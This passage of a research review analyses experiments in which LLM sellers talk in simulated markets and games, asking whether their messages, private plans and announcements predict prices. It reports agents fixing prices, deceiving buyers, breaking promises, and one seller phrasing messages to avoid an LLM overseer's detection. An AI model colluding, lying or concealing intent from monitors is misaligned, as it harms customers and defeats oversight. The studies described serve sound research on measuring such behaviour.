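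They made these changes in replays, which rebuild the prompt from a past round, alter the message and record the probability of each action. A replay measures only the immediate effect, because the history stays the same. To measure effects on later rounds, a researcher can copy the whole market, change one copy and run both, as Tran and Yu did with forced price cuts. They gave both copies the same random seeds so that the agents would answer identically until the change reached them.

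This works less well with commercial models. Tran and Yu also ran copies with no change. The copies gave the same answers in 94 to 98 percent of calls on the researchers' own servers, but in only 23 to 45 percent through OpenAI's interface. When identical prompts produce different answers most of the time, a single altered message proves little, so the researcher has to average over many pairs.

The same method can test whether a private plan affects the agent's own price. Fish and colleagues implanted plans for this purpose.

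### Counting sessions instead of rounds

The 5-point gap in Market 1 is small, but a standard test that treats the 1,000 agent-rounds as independent gives a p-value of about 0.04, which many researchers would call significant. The 200 agent-rounds without a statement had 170 high prices, and ten more would have brought them to 90 percent and closed the gap. A single run of low prices in one session could account for the whole difference.

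Rounds in a session share a history, and so do the agents. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) gave eight copies of one model private briefs on a budget decision, let them talk for 30 rounds, and compared their answers to a personality questionnaire before and after. Summed over five traits, the answers shifted by about 0.9 points more than in runs where the copies had these briefs but did not talk. Agents that wrote the same amount alone showed about three quarters of this extra shift, so much of it may come from accumulating text rather than from interaction. In either case, the copies are no longer interchangeable after a long session.

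Zheng and colleagues count each run as one observation. Their main comparison has eight runs with talk and five without. There are 1,287 ways to divide thirteen runs into groups of eight and five, and in one scenario the true division gave the most extreme difference, for a p-value of 1/1,287, or 0.0008. With three runs per condition there are only 20 divisions, so the two-sided p-value cannot fall below 0.10, and the test cannot reach the usual 0.05 threshold however many rounds or messages each run contains.

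Another way to respect the sessions is to resample them. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) gives a recipe called the cluster bootstrap:

1. Draw runs at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original data.
2. Within each chosen run, draw agents in the same way.
3. Recompute the statistic, such as phi.
4. Repeat many times, and take the range that holds the middle 95 percent of the results.

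When sellers react to each other, it is safer to skip the second step and keep each session whole, as Lorè and colleagues do with their pairs. The results can differ greatly from those of ordinary resampling. In one test in *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026), a cluster bootstrap gave intervals about 1.5 times as wide as those from a method that treated every conversation as independent. Discarding more than half the data would widen the intervals by roughly the same amount.

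Resampling does not make up for having very few sessions. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends the cluster bootstrap as a check on other methods, not as the default remedy for small samples. It also notes that the right unit of analysis depends on the claim. Many sessions with one model can support a claim about how that model behaves, but a comparison of models has only as many observations as there are models.

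### Forecasting held-out sessions

To test whether statements improve forecasts based on the history alone, a researcher can fit two models to some of the sessions. One uses only the history, including earlier prices and the round number, and the other also uses the statement. Both then forecast prices in sessions not used for fitting.

A natural score is log loss, the average of −log₂ of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. In Market 2, a forecaster that uses only the 74 percent base rate scores 0.83 bits, and one that also uses the statements scores 0.47. The difference, 0.36 bits, is again the mutual information. When both forecasters also use the history, the difference estimates how much predictive information the statements add beyond the history.

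The researcher should hold out whole sessions for testing, because neighboring rounds are so alike that testing on round 21 after training on round 20 nearly repeats the training data. If a forecaster trained on the messages fits accidental patterns in their wording, it will predict new sessions less accurately than one trained without them, so the measured gain from the messages can be negative.

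Lowe and colleagues trained networks to predict an agent's action from the information available to its opponent, with and without the agent's message. Leaving out the message did not significantly reduce accuracy, because the networks could already predict the action from the payoffs.

### The TruthMarketTwin announcement protocol

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proposes an experiment in which theory predicts that announcements carry no information. It uses the paper's simulated online marketplace, TruthMarketTwin, where ten LLM sellers trade with ten LLM buyers for ten rounds. The paper gives the protocol and its predictions in an appendix but reports no results from the experiment.

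The sellers compete on quality, because the platform fixes the prices. A high-quality item costs 4 dollars to make and sells for 8, and a low-quality item costs 2 and sells for 3. Buyers learn the true quality only after they pay. A seller who advertises honestly earns 4 dollars on a high-quality item and 1 on a low-quality item, but can earn 6 by selling a low-quality item as high-quality. A seller can also sell a high-quality item as low-quality at a loss of 1 dollar, perhaps to build a reputation.

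Before listing its goods, each seller announces a strategy to the other sellers: truthful, deceptive, loss-leader or nothing. All announce at the same time, and the announcements stay in the agents' memories but bind nobody. The software then classifies what each seller actually listed by where most of its budget went. Every announcement is thus kept, broken or withheld, and Lei and colleagues would compute four measures:

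- the commitment rate, or the share of a seller's announcements that it keeps
- the mutual information between the announcement and the realized strategy
- the response of a seller's deception to the number of other sellers who announced deception
- a collusion index, different from the one for prices, which is how often two sellers who both announced deception both deceive, minus how often any two sellers both deceive

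The prediction of zero follows from the payoffs. In the basic version, buyers have enough money to buy everything, so every item sells whatever the seller's reputation. With a budget of 18 dollars, a seller can make nine low-quality items and earn 54 by passing them off as high quality, or make four high-quality items, list them honestly and earn 16. Deception is the best choice in every round, whatever the other sellers do or announce, so knowing which round is last does not change the prediction. Sellers also have nothing to coordinate, because no seller's profit depends on another's listing, and every equilibrium is a babbling one.

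If every seller always deceives, the mutual information is zero because the action never varies. The commitment rate can still be above zero, because a seller that always deceives but announces one of the three strategies at random will keep a third of its announcements. Lei and colleagues therefore compare the rate with what it would be if announcements and actions were unrelated.

The mutual information estimate needs a similar baseline, because it can't be negative, so chance pushes it above zero on average when data are limited. The study's other experiments used five runs; if this one did too, it would have 500 seller-rounds. With four possible announcements and three strategies, that much data would give an average estimate of about 0.009 bits even if announcements and strategies were unrelated. That is three times the figure for Market 1, and the average would be higher if the rounds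 are not independent. Shuffling the announcements between runs and recomputing the estimate would show how much to expect by chance.

The confounds described above could affect the collusion index. All the sellers are copies of GPT-4o, and in the market without announcements, they reasoned more about deception in the last rounds. If announcements of deception also increased late in the game, pairs who announced it would deceive more often than the average pair, even if they hadn't influenced each other. Comparing pairs within the same round would remove that effect.

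Lei and colleagues plan two variations. In one, buyers' money is scarce, so one seller's deception can hurt the others' future sales and collusion could in theory be profitable. In the other, a seller can back its claim of high quality with an 8-dollar deposit, which it loses if a buyer successfully challenges the claim. Deceiving then earns 6 − 8p on average, where p is the chance of a challenge. This is less than the 4 an honest seller earns when p exceeds 1/4. Only a dishonest seller stands to lose the deposit, so offering one can carry information that an announcement cannot. If the agents behave as the theory assumes, their listings should match their deposits and be unrelated to their announcements.

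In the market that Lei and colleagues ran without deposits, theory predicts that every sale is deceptive, but only about 13 percent were. Because actions vary in that market, it could be used to test whether announcements predict them.

In every round, Lei and colleagues also interviewed the sellers in that market, asking whether they would switch to low quality if this were the final round. The question was not added to the sellers' memory. Every seller answered yes every time. The researchers read this as a plan to exploit the end of the game, but because the answers never varied, they have no mutual information with the sellers' actions and cannot help predict which sellers will cheat.

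## Market experiments in which LLM sellers can talk

Since 2023, several research groups have let LLM sellers talk in simulated markets and recorded the prices that followed. Nearly all of them studied how a message channel between sellers affects the market. There is much less evidence on whether a seller does what it wrote, or changes its price because of what another seller wrote.

### Early experiments with two GPT-4 sellers

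Han, Wu and Xiao (2023), in *"Guinea Pig Trials" Utilizing GPT*, had two copies of GPT-4 run competing firms. Each unit costs a firm 2 to make, and firm 1 sells

q₁ = 1400 − 200p₁ + 100p₂

units per round, with the same formula reversed for firm 2. The Nash price is 6 and the monopoly price is 8. Each firm earns 3,200 per round if both charge 6, 3,500 if both charge 7, and 3,600 if both charge 8. A firm that cuts its price to 6.50 while the other stays at 8 earns 4,050. By the discount-factor condition, two firms can therefore keep the price at 8 if they value next round's profit at about 53 percent or more of this round's.

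The prompt gave each agent the results of the last 20 rounds. Every 20 rounds, the agent reviewed a summary of up to 400 past rounds and revised its strategy. The instructions stated that the game was not zero-sum and encouraged the agent to explore different prices. In the version with talk, the firms could exchange up to three messages on any topic before setting each price.

Without talk, prices settled at around 7. With talk, the firms began openly discussing their pricing within the first 20 rounds, and prices came very close to 8 after about 1,000 rounds. Han and colleagues also found that prices took fewer than 50 rounds to become steady somewhere between 6 and 8 with talk, and more than 300 without it.

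Talk affected customers more than firms. Raising the price from 7 to 8 doubles the price-based collusion index from 0.5 to 1 but increases each firm's profit by only 100 per round, or about 3 percent.

The evidence for this effect is thin, because the appendix lists only one full run with talk. Han and colleagues saved the market from that run after 400 rounds and continued it twice, once with the channel open and once with it closed. Prices settled when the channel was closed, but when it was open, the firms kept trying small changes and prices kept rising slowly. The shared history rules out many other explanations, but a single pair of continuations could still differ by chance.

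The wording of the prompt may matter as much as the communication channel. In markets without talk, agents not told to explore hardly changed their prices in 400 rounds, and agents told to price aggressively alternated between collusion and price wars. Han and colleagues did not test either kind of agent with talk, so they measured the effect of talk only on agents whose prompt encouraged them to experiment.

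Han and colleagues observed that the two firms often discussed a price change before making it. They did not count how often a change followed such a discussion, or how often the firms changed prices without discussing it first. They also suggest that these conversations built trust and made price wars less likely, but they did not alter any messages to test this.

*Shall We Team Up* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar experiment by a team that included all three of the earlier authors. It used the same benchmark prices, with five runs per setting. The researchers avoided phrases such as "price war" that might reveal what the experiment was about. When the firms could talk, they made explicit price agreements within the first 30 rounds, and prices then climbed slowly to near 8. Without talk, prices settled at around 7 by round 400. When the researchers stopped communication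 after 400 rounds of talk, prices settled between 7 and 8.

The slow climb shows that an early agreement can be a poor guide to the next price. In round 20 of one run, Firm 2 proposed exploring different prices while keeping "a reasonable price difference", and Firm 1 agreed. A reader could have guessed from this that prices would change together, but not by how much or how soon. Later agreements named a specific price instead of a range, and prices then fluctuated less. Specific agreements may be better predictors, but firms can also name a price more easily once both are already charging it.

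In another experiment in the same paper, some agents agreed only in general terms and then made different choices. Twenty-four agents each picked a number from 0 to 100, and the winner was whoever came closest to two thirds of the average. They could first discuss the game for up to three rounds. With GPT-4, more discussion made the choices more alike. With Claude 3 Sonnet, the choices became more alike after one round but then spread out again. Wu and colleagues found that the Claude agents discussed strategy in the abstract and rarely mentioned specific numbers, and that some then chose 66 and others 33.

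When Wu and colleagues encouraged the agents in the pricing game to cooperate, prices reached the monopoly level in about 200 rounds. Prices rose more slowly without this encouragement, which they take as a sign that the agents learned from experience rather than simply recalling the answer from their training data. They describe their findings as a proof of concept because they relied mainly on one version of GPT-4.

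Neves and Bussmann (2026), in *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, used the same general approach in English and Portuguese. They report that two LLM sellers kept prices above the competitive level without being told to, that the language affected the outcome, and that communication strengthened the effect.

### A market with buyers who can refuse

In both GPT-4 duopolies, a formula decided how much customers bought, but Agrawal and colleagues used LLM buyers, who could hold out for a better price. Five buyers and five sellers, all GPT-4.1 in the basic version, traded metal in lots for 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer. Each round, every buyer could bid for one lot and every seller could offer one. The software matched the highest bids with the lowest asking prices, and a pair traded at the midpoint of their two prices if the bid was at least as high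 as the asking price.

The first offers can affect a whole session, so the software set them at random, with bids between 80 and 85 and asks between 95 and 100. The sellers could see recent offers and past trades. Their instructions were to maximize profit by the end of round 30, balancing high margins against the need to make sales. They could also send the other sellers one message per round, and the prompt contained no suggestions about what to write.

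The competitive price of 90 is a weaker benchmark than the Nash price in the duopolies. At any price between 80 and 100, all five sellers want to sell a unit and all five buyers want to buy one, so supply equals demand throughout that range. Agrawal and colleagues took the midpoint. A trade at 96 could therefore mean that the sellers colluded, or just that they bargained harder than the buyers.

When the sellers could send messages, their average ask stayed above 90 and their asks became more alike over the session. Without messages, they stopped asking more than 90 after the first ten rounds. Average trade prices differed by less than 3 dollars between the two conditions, and the sellers' total profit was lower with messages.

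Fewer trades would explain the lower profit. Dividing total profit by average profit per trade gives about 43 trades per session with messages and 79 without, out of a possible 150. This is a rough estimate, because the published prices are averages over rounds, not trades. It suggests that the sellers used the channel to encourage each other to hold out for prices that buyers often refused. By the same arithmetic, the buyers' total gain fell from about 980 dollars to about 410.

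The sellers who could talk earned more from their high asks towards the end of the session, but being able to talk did not benefit them on average over the whole session. This therefore doesn't count as executed collusion. It looks more like an attempt to collude that cost both sides money.

### Coordination scores and prices

To measure intent, Agrawal and colleagues had an LLM judge, GPT-4.1-mini, rate each seller's reasoning in each round from 1 (no coordination) to 4 (high coordination). They left out the messages to see how much intent showed in the reasoning alone. The table shows how the scores and market outcomes changed between conditions. An asterisk marks differences where the 95 percent intervals do not overlap.

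| Comparison | Coordination score | Asking prices | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages vs. no messages | Higher | Higher | 90.52 vs. 87.71 | 451 vs. 613 |
| GPT-4.1 sellers vs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers | Higher | Higher | 91.44 vs. 88.63 | 603 vs. 536 |
| Pressure from the CEO vs. none | Higher | Higher | 96.26 vs. 90.52* | 378 vs. 451 |
| Oversight vs. none | Lower | Lower | 86.24 vs. 90.52* | 365 vs. 451 |
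| Pressure and oversight vs. neither | Higher | Higher | 96.16 vs. 90.52* | 450 vs. 451 |

The scores, asking prices and average trade prices moved in the same direction in all five comparisons, though only three of the price differences are clear. Profit did not follow the scores, so the scores seem to track asking prices better than profit.

These comparisons are between groups, so they do not show that a seller with a high score asks for more than another seller in the same session. Agrawal and colleagues do not report a correlation between individual scores and asks, and the markets without messages give a reason not to assume one. In those markets, the judge still found some tendency to coordinate in the sellers' reasoning after they had stopped asking more than 90.

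The scores are also not independent of the prices. The judge read each seller's memory note for the round, and the sellers' prompt required the note to include their ask. If a seller wrote that it had kept its ask at 96.77, the judge could take the price as a sign of coordination. A fairer test would remove the prices from the text before scoring.

Each seller filled in a form with a reflection on past rounds and a plan for the current one, then the ask, and then a memory note, a message and an updated strategy. Only the reflection and the plan could therefore predict that round's ask, but the judge gave a single score that also covered the memory note and the updated strategy. A message such as "let's hold firm" could be tested only against later asks.

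Agrawal and colleagues tested the judge's consistency by having it score 500 rounds ten times each. The scores agreed closely (a coefficient of about 0.95 out of 1). This rules out much random error in the scores, but it doesn't rule out systematic error, such as always mistaking patience for coordination.

Mixing models did not clearly help or hurt the sellers. Groups of three GPT-4.1 and two Claude sellers had the highest average profit, at about 638, but their interval overlaps widely with those of the other groups. The GPT-4.1 sellers earned about 603 in this comparison and only 451 in the basic version, although they could send messages in both. This may be because the buyers in this comparison were a mixture of both models. Such a large difference between groups of the same sellers makes it hard to conclude much from the profit figures.

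### Pressure and oversight

In the pressure condition, each seller's prompt included a message from the company's CEO, who warned that management was tracking the seller's average trade price and would "decommission" a seller that did not keep healthy profit margins. Scores were very high from the start, and trades took place at about 96.

This is the clearest price effect in the study, but it is weak evidence that intent to collude predicts high prices. Under the CEO's scoring system, a low-priced sale lowers a seller's average price but a missed sale does not, so a seller had reason to ask for a high price even if it did not expect the others to cooperate. Agrawal and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that the sellers were simply all more reluctant to lower their prices. The CEO's message could have produced both the high scores and the high asks.

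In round 10, for example, one seller noted that the sellers had kept their asks high but had made no trades. It then planned to hold its ask at 96.77, did so, and urged the others to stay above 96.57. The plan matched the price and the message, but it added nothing to the forecast because the seller was only repeating its previous ask. In the first round, a seller asked for 97.56, a price the software had assigned it at random, and told the others to hold firm.

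*Sticky Collusion* (2026) reports the same inertia in five further sessions of this market with messages and pressure from the CEO. In each hour, all five sellers asked the same price, and prices did not change even after the experimenters removed the pressure.

The oversight condition added an LLM overseer that read the sellers' messages. The prompt included a warning that sellers would lose their trading license if they colluded. Once the overseer gave a message the highest possible collusion score, the software limited all later messages to five characters. Some sellers kept trying to coordinate with messages such as "wait" or a downward arrow. Collusion scores and asking prices fell, and the average trade price dropped to 86.24.

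The sellers were warned, monitored and cut off from the channel all at once, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of these changes. Losing the channel might explain much of the drop, because the price was close to the 87.71 that sellers reached without messages. But when sellers faced both pressure and oversight, the price was about as high as under pressure alone, even though the overseer intervened there too, so sellers under pressure apparently did not need full messages to keep their prices up.

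Oversight may also have affected what the messages revealed. One seller planned to appear open to sharing information "without signaling collusion or price fixing", then sent a friendly note asking the other sellers whether they were seeing much interest from buyers. The note alone would not have revealed the seller's concern with how it looked.

Agrawal and colleagues address only one of the three questions, whether talk raises prices, and they answer it only partly. A researcher could test whether a seller's own statements predict its asks by comparing each plan in the existing records with the ask that followed, controlling for the seller's previous ask.

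### Messages and trades in Mazur's auctions

Lech Mazur's *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes auctions with three LLM buyers and three LLM sellers, each lasting eight rounds. The agents submitted sealed bids and asks, and matched pairs traded at the midpoint. They could see past trades but not each other's current offers. The prompt told them to maximize their total profit and did not suggest coordinating. It let them send messages to any buyer or seller who accepted them, or stay silent.

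Many of the messages are explicit attempts to coordinate prices. A seller running on xAI's Grok 4 announced that it would ask for 90 and told the other sellers to ask for 91 or more. Another Grok 4 seller assigned the three sellers prices of 67, 68 and 68 for the round. Some sellers proposed taking turns to make the best sale. One running on OpenAI's o4-mini said it would ask for 79 and, to get the match itself, asked another seller to stay at 80 or above. It promised to rotate in the next round.

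OpenAI's o3 then read the logs of each game and gave the agents an "illegality score" out of 10. Mazur reports that Grok 4 scored at least 7 in 75 percent of games, DeepSeek R1 in 71 percent, o3 itself in 51 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 39 percent, Claude Opus 4 in 36 percent, GPT-4o in 23 percent and Grok 3 Beta, the lowest, in 19 percent. These models are from 2025 or earlier, and the ranking may not hold for their successors.

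The scores show that models from several developers proposed and agreed to fix prices in their messages without being prompted to. They do not show that prices rose, because Mazur gives no table of prices, trades or profits and no comparison with auctions in which sellers could not send messages. A seller that proposed a minimum of 70 and then asked for 60 could still have received a high score for the proposal.

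The limited evidence about trades comes mostly from the agents' own messages. A seller running on Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that the group had pushed the trading price from 66 to 83, and one running on Claude Opus 4 reported four trades at 70 or more. Both claims could be true, but changes in the agents' costs and valuations could also have raised prices. Researchers could check by comparing such claims with the trading record, and the prices sellers announced with the prices they submitted. Mazur's messages would suit this well because many of them name an exact price, a seller and a round.

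The scores also combine agreements among sellers with deals between a seller and a buyer. When Mazur turned off messages between agents in the same role, o3 still gave several agents scores of 9 or 10. In one such game, a Claude Opus 4 seller agreed with a buyer that it would ask for 40 and the buyer would bid 64, so that they would trade at 52, and it confirmed the arrangement six times. Such deals may break the auction's rules and leave out other traders, but they are not seller cartels that keep prices up. Some pushed prices down, as when a DeepSeek V3 seller arranged to trade below the minimum prices of rival sellers.

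Agents can have an incentive to break their promises in these deals. A DeepSeek R1 seller told a buyer to bid 50 while the seller asked for 14, so they would trade at 32. If the buyer believed this and expected no competition, it could bid 20 and pay only 17. The high bid protects the buyer from losing the match to another buyer, so its incentive to keep its word depends on what the other buyers do. The Claude seller kept confirming its deal, which suggests that some of these promises held, at least where both sides were making money from them.

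The prompt may have made collusion more likely by describing each agent as purely an execution algorithm and placing risk checks outside its responsibility. This could reasonably be read to mean that someone else was responsible for legal compliance. Mazur lists testing an explicit ban on coordinating prices as future work.

### The same game for people and language models

Lee and Hoffman (2020), in *How much you talk matters*, varied how often human sellers could talk. In each group, three people set prices every round, and the lowest price won the sale. Nobody could communicate in the first ten rounds, and every group converged to the price at which sellers earn nothing. In the next ten rounds, sellers could send text messages before every round or only before every second, third, fourth or fifth round, depending on the condition.

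All the groups tried to collude once they could send messages, but only those that could talk before every round kept the price up, and they moved it towards the level that maximized their joint profit. Because every group tried to collude, the attempts were a poor guide to the price over the ten rounds, and how often a group could talk was a much better one.

Lee and Hoffman conclude that cheap talk works only when sellers can continuously monitor each other or converse. This seems at odds with Fonseca and Normann's finding that sellers kept colluding after the chat closed. One difference is that Fonseca and Normann's sellers had talked before every round for at least 20 rounds, whereas Lee and Hoffman's groups on the sparsest schedule had only two chances to talk. Regular talk may also let sellers repair an agreement after one of them cheats, as it seems to have done in Cooper and Kühn's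 experiment.

*Bertrand_AI* (Lee, 2026) is a public dataset from a version of this game adapted for LLM sellers. It covers 240 groups of three sellers. Each group plays 30 rounds, compared with 20 in the 2020 paper, for a total of 7,200 group-rounds. The dataset has 20 groups for each combination of six communication schedules and two group types. Mixed groups have one seller each from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, while uniform groups have three separate sessions of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

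For every round, the dataset records the three prices, the market price, the profits, the full chat and the sellers' speaking order. It also includes one sentence from each seller explaining its price. There seems to be no published analysis of the data, so we can't yet tell from it whether LLM sellers depend on regular talk as people did.

The data collection dates in the description, March and April 2025, appear to be wrong. Anthropic had released Claude 3.7 Sonnet only that February, and Sonnet 4.6 came several versions later. The intended dates were most likely March and April 2026, shortly before Lee published the dataset in May. Either the year or the model name must be wrong, and anyone repeating the experiment or comparing it with others will need to know which.

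The data could help answer all three questions. Comparing the schedules would show whether more frequent talk leads to higher prices. On schedules with silent rounds, a researcher could count how many pass before a seller charges less than the last price it promised. Comparing that promise with the seller's previous price would show whether the promise improved the forecast. The one-sentence explanations are less suitable as forecasts because each seller wrote its explanation along with the price.

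Lee randomized the order in which the sellers speak, so the experiment can be used to test whether messages influence the listeners. If the Gemini and GPT-4o sellers charged more in rounds when Claude spoke first, the difference could not come from the market's history or from how the models usually price. It would have to come through the conversation.

Comparing the mixed groups with the uniform ones will be harder because Gemini is the only model in both. If the mixed groups collude less, the cause could be the mixture itself, or it could be that Claude or GPT-4o sellers collude less whichever models they are grouped with.

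## Private plans and public promises as predictors of action

In the markets where sellers could talk, researchers recorded messages and prices but rarely compared a seller's messages with that seller's next price. Shi and colleagues compare words with actions in every round, though in simple games rather than markets. Their agents write both a private plan and a public announcement, so a reader can compare how well each predicts the same action. In theory, the plan should be the better predictor, because an agent cannot mislead anyone with a note that only it reads.

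### From plan to announcement to action

Five agents play each game for ten rounds. A round has four steps:

1. Each agent writes a private plan. The prompt asks what action it intends to take, what it will announce and how it will react to the others' announcements.
2. The agents take turns announcing an action, with a short message. Those who speak later see what the earlier speakers announced.
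3. Each agent reads all the announcements, together with its own plan, and chooses its action in private.
4. The software reveals the actions and payoffs. Each agent then gives every other agent a trust score from 1 to 5 and a short assessment, which go into the prompt for its next plan.

The prompts do not give the number of rounds, so the agents cannot reason backward from a known last round. The first-round prompts also leave out the fact that the game will repeat, so an agent has little reason to protect its reputation at the start.

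An agent breaks its commitment when its action differs from its announcement. Shi and colleagues then ask how many of these deviations the agent had already planned:

premeditation rate = (broken announcements that also differed from the plan) / (all broken announcements)

An agent makes a premeditated deviation when it plans to order an expensive meal, announces a cheap one and then orders the expensive one. If it plans and announces the cheap meal but orders the expensive one, it has also broken its commitment, but the paper calls this deviation "impulsive".

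The paper's formula for premeditation does not quite match its written description in games with more than two choices. Suppose an agent plans to contribute 5 tokens, announces 3 and contributes 1. Its action matches neither its plan nor its announcement. The formula counts this as premeditation, but the description does not. This mismatch cannot occur with two choices, because if the plan and the action both differ from the announcement, they must be the same.

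### How often the agents broke their announcements

Shi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama-4-Maverick. The table covers groups of five copies of one model, and each entry is based on 1,000 actions. The first number is the percentage of announcements that the agents broke, and the number in parentheses is the premeditation rate, calculated from the paper's counts.

| Game | Choice | GPT-5.2 | Claude | Llama |
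|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | Cheap or expensive meal, with the bill split equally | 96.7 (99.9) | 26.7 (98) | 98.4 (99.8) |
| El Farol Bar | Going pays 10 if at most two go and −5 otherwise; staying home pays 0 | 49.3 (32) | 36.6 (74) | 98.6 (100) |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | Volunteering pays 0; not volunteering pays 1 if someone else does and −5 if nobody does | 29.2 (4.5) | 61.9 (44) | 65.7 (87) |
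| Tragedy of the Commons | Catch 0–5 fish; all get nothing if the total exceeds 15 | 74.2 (54) | 53.8 (89) | 10.1 (28) |
| Public Goods | Put 0–5 tokens in a pool, which grows by half and is split equally | 25.5 (92) | 19.8 (92) | 87.6 (95) |
| Weakest Link | Effort of 0–5; each gets three times the lowest effort minus twice its own | 15.3 (76) | 0.0 (–) | 25.0 (75) |

No model was consistently honest or dishonest across games. The range was 15.3 to 96.7 percent for GPT-5.2, 0 to 61.9 percent for Claude and 10.1 to 98.6 percent for Llama, so a model's record in one game is a poor predictor of its reliability in another. The paper's conclusion gives a range of 0 to 98.6 percent "for the same model", but this combines Claude's lowest figure with Llama's highest.

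Incentives explain some of this variation. In Weakest Link, an agent that plans a low effort gains nothing if the others work harder than it does, so it has no reason to promise more. In Public Goods, every agent gains from the others' contributions whatever it does itself, so promises to contribute are not credible. In the first round, before they had seen any results, the three models broke 89 to 100 percent of their announcements in Public Goods. In Weakest Link, GPT-5.2 broke 57 percent, Claude 0 percent and Llama 72 percent. These rates are lower, but those for GPT-5.2 and Llama are still well above what theory would predict for agents with no reason to lie.

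The three cases with the most broken announcements were GPT-5.2 and Llama in the Diner's Dilemma and Llama in El Farol. In each, the premeditation rate was above 90 percent, meaning that when the agent broke an announcement, it had nearly always written down the action it later took. But in the Tragedy of the Commons, GPT-5.2 broke almost three quarters of its announcements, and its plans had indicated only about half of those deviations.

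The clearest exception is GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where only 4.5 percent of the deviations were premeditated. In 27.9 percent of all cases, the agent's plan matched its announcement but it did something else. Shi and colleagues suggest that the agents were reacting to each other's announcements. An agent that planned to volunteer no longer needed to after another announced that it would. The share of broken announcements rose from 10 percent in the first round to between 31 and 38 percent from the fourth round on.

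Such a change of mind may be less impulsive than the label suggests. The planning prompt includes a question about how the agent will react to the others, so an agent could write that it will volunteer unless someone else offers to. If another agent then offers and the first one doesn't volunteer, it has followed its plan, but the premeditation rate would miss this because it uses only the single intended action.

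### Plans and announcements as forecasts

The premeditation rate covers only broken announcements, so it doesn't measure how often plans matched actions overall. For the games with two choices, the paper's counts are enough to calculate this. The plan matched the action when the agent was honest throughout or made a premeditated deviation. The announcement matched the action when the agent was honest throughout or planned to lie but then kept its word. The last column of the next table gives the model's most common action and its approximate frequency, which follow from the mean and spread of the payoffs.

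| Game and model | Plan matched action | Announcement matched action | Most common action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 | 99.9% | 3.3% | Expensive, 100% |
| Diner's Dilemma, Claude | 99.5% | 73.3% | Expensive, 99.9% |
| Diner's Dilemma, Llama | 99.4% | 1.6% | Cheap, 99.5% |
| El Farol, GPT-5.2 | 61.5% | 50.7% | Go, 58% |
| El Farol, Claude | 68.4% | 63.4% | Stay, 53% |
| El Farol, Llama | 100% | 1.4% | Stay, 99.9% |
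| Volunteer's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 | 53.7% | 70.8% | No, 79% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma, Claude | 64.4% | 38.1% | No, 73% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma, Llama | 90.5% | 34.3% | Yes, 72% |

The plan matched the action more often than the announcement did in eight of the nine cases, as theory would suggest. However, the base rate weakens this evidence for reading private plans. In the four cases where the plan was almost always right, the model chose the same action almost every time, so a forecaster could have predicted it equally well from the base rate alone.

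The other five cases are a fairer test. Predicting that each agent would do what its plan literally said was clearly more accurate than using the base rate for Claude in El Farol and Llama in the Volunteer's Dilemma, and slightly more accurate for GPT-5.2 in El Farol. Llama's plans, which were right 90.5 percent of the time, also beat a simple rule based on the round number. Nobody volunteered in the first round, so predicting "no" for that round and "yes" afterwards would have been right about 82 percent of the time.

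In the Volunteer's Dilemma, the plans of GPT-5.2 and Claude predicted their actions less accurately than always forecasting "no". The plans could still be informative if, for instance, agents that planned to volunteer did so more often than agents that didn't, but testing this requires the individual records.

In the Volunteer's Dilemma, GPT-5.2's announcements probably predicted its actions better than its plans did because the announcements came later. Each agent wrote its plan before hearing from anyone, but most announced after hearing at least one other agent. The best choice in this game depends on what the others do, so the announcements were based on better information. In the Diner's Dilemma, the expensive meal always gives the higher payoff, so nothing an agent hears should change its choice. A sincere plan can therefore still be a poor predictor if the agent learns something important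 after writing it.

The agents also reread their plans before acting, which may have made them more likely to follow through. A fairer test of how well plans predict actions would keep some groups from rereading their plans.

### Broken announcements with cooperative actions

In the Diner's Dilemma, five agents split the bill equally. The expensive meal gives 10 in enjoyment and costs 8, and the cheap meal gives 5 and costs 2. An agent that switches from cheap to expensive enjoys 5 more but pays only 1.20 of the extra 6, so it gains 3.80, while each of the other four pays 1.20 more. The obvious way to cheat is therefore to break a promise to order the cheap meal.

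GPT-5.2 nearly always announced CHEAP and always ordered EXPENSIVE, which left everyone with the Nash payoff of 2. Llama broke its announcements almost as often, but it announced EXPENSIVE and then ordered CHEAP, the cooperative choice. A table of broken promises would make the two models look about equally unreliable, even though GPT-5.2 always defected and Llama almost always cooperated. The paper does not explain why Llama announced EXPENSIVE before cooperating. The incentives don't explain it either, because an agent that announces EXPENSIVE gives the others no reason to cooperate.

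Even so, the announcements could help an observer who is equally likely to meet GPT-5.2 or Llama and does not know which it has met. Without an announcement, the two meals are equally likely. An observer who forecasts the opposite of every announcement will be right about 98 percent of the time. The mutual information between the announcements and the actions is about 0.83 bits, out of a possible 1. Most of this information is about which model made the announcement, so the announcements add almost nothing once the observer knows the model.

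The observer would have more difficulty predicting meals from announcements if the group might also include Claude. After the first round, Claude usually announced EXPENSIVE and chose that meal, whereas the same announcement from Llama would predict the other meal.

The agents' own trust scores were no better an indicator of cooperation. The Llama agents gave each other an average score of 1.07 out of 5, while ordering the meal that benefited the group 99.5 percent of the time. The prompt defines a score of 1 as meaning that the other player "will definitely defect/lie", which combines two behaviors that did not always occur together. The average among the GPT-5.2 agents, which lied and defected, was nearly the same at 1.17.

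### Honest announcements without cooperation

Agents also became more honest without cooperating more. All the Claude agents broke their announcements in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma. Only 6 percent did in the second round, and the figure stayed between 12 and 28 percent after that. Their average trust in each other rose from 1.00 to 2.92. But the payoffs imply that they ordered the cheap meal only once in 1,000 choices. They had stopped promising to cooperate and mostly announced that they would defect.

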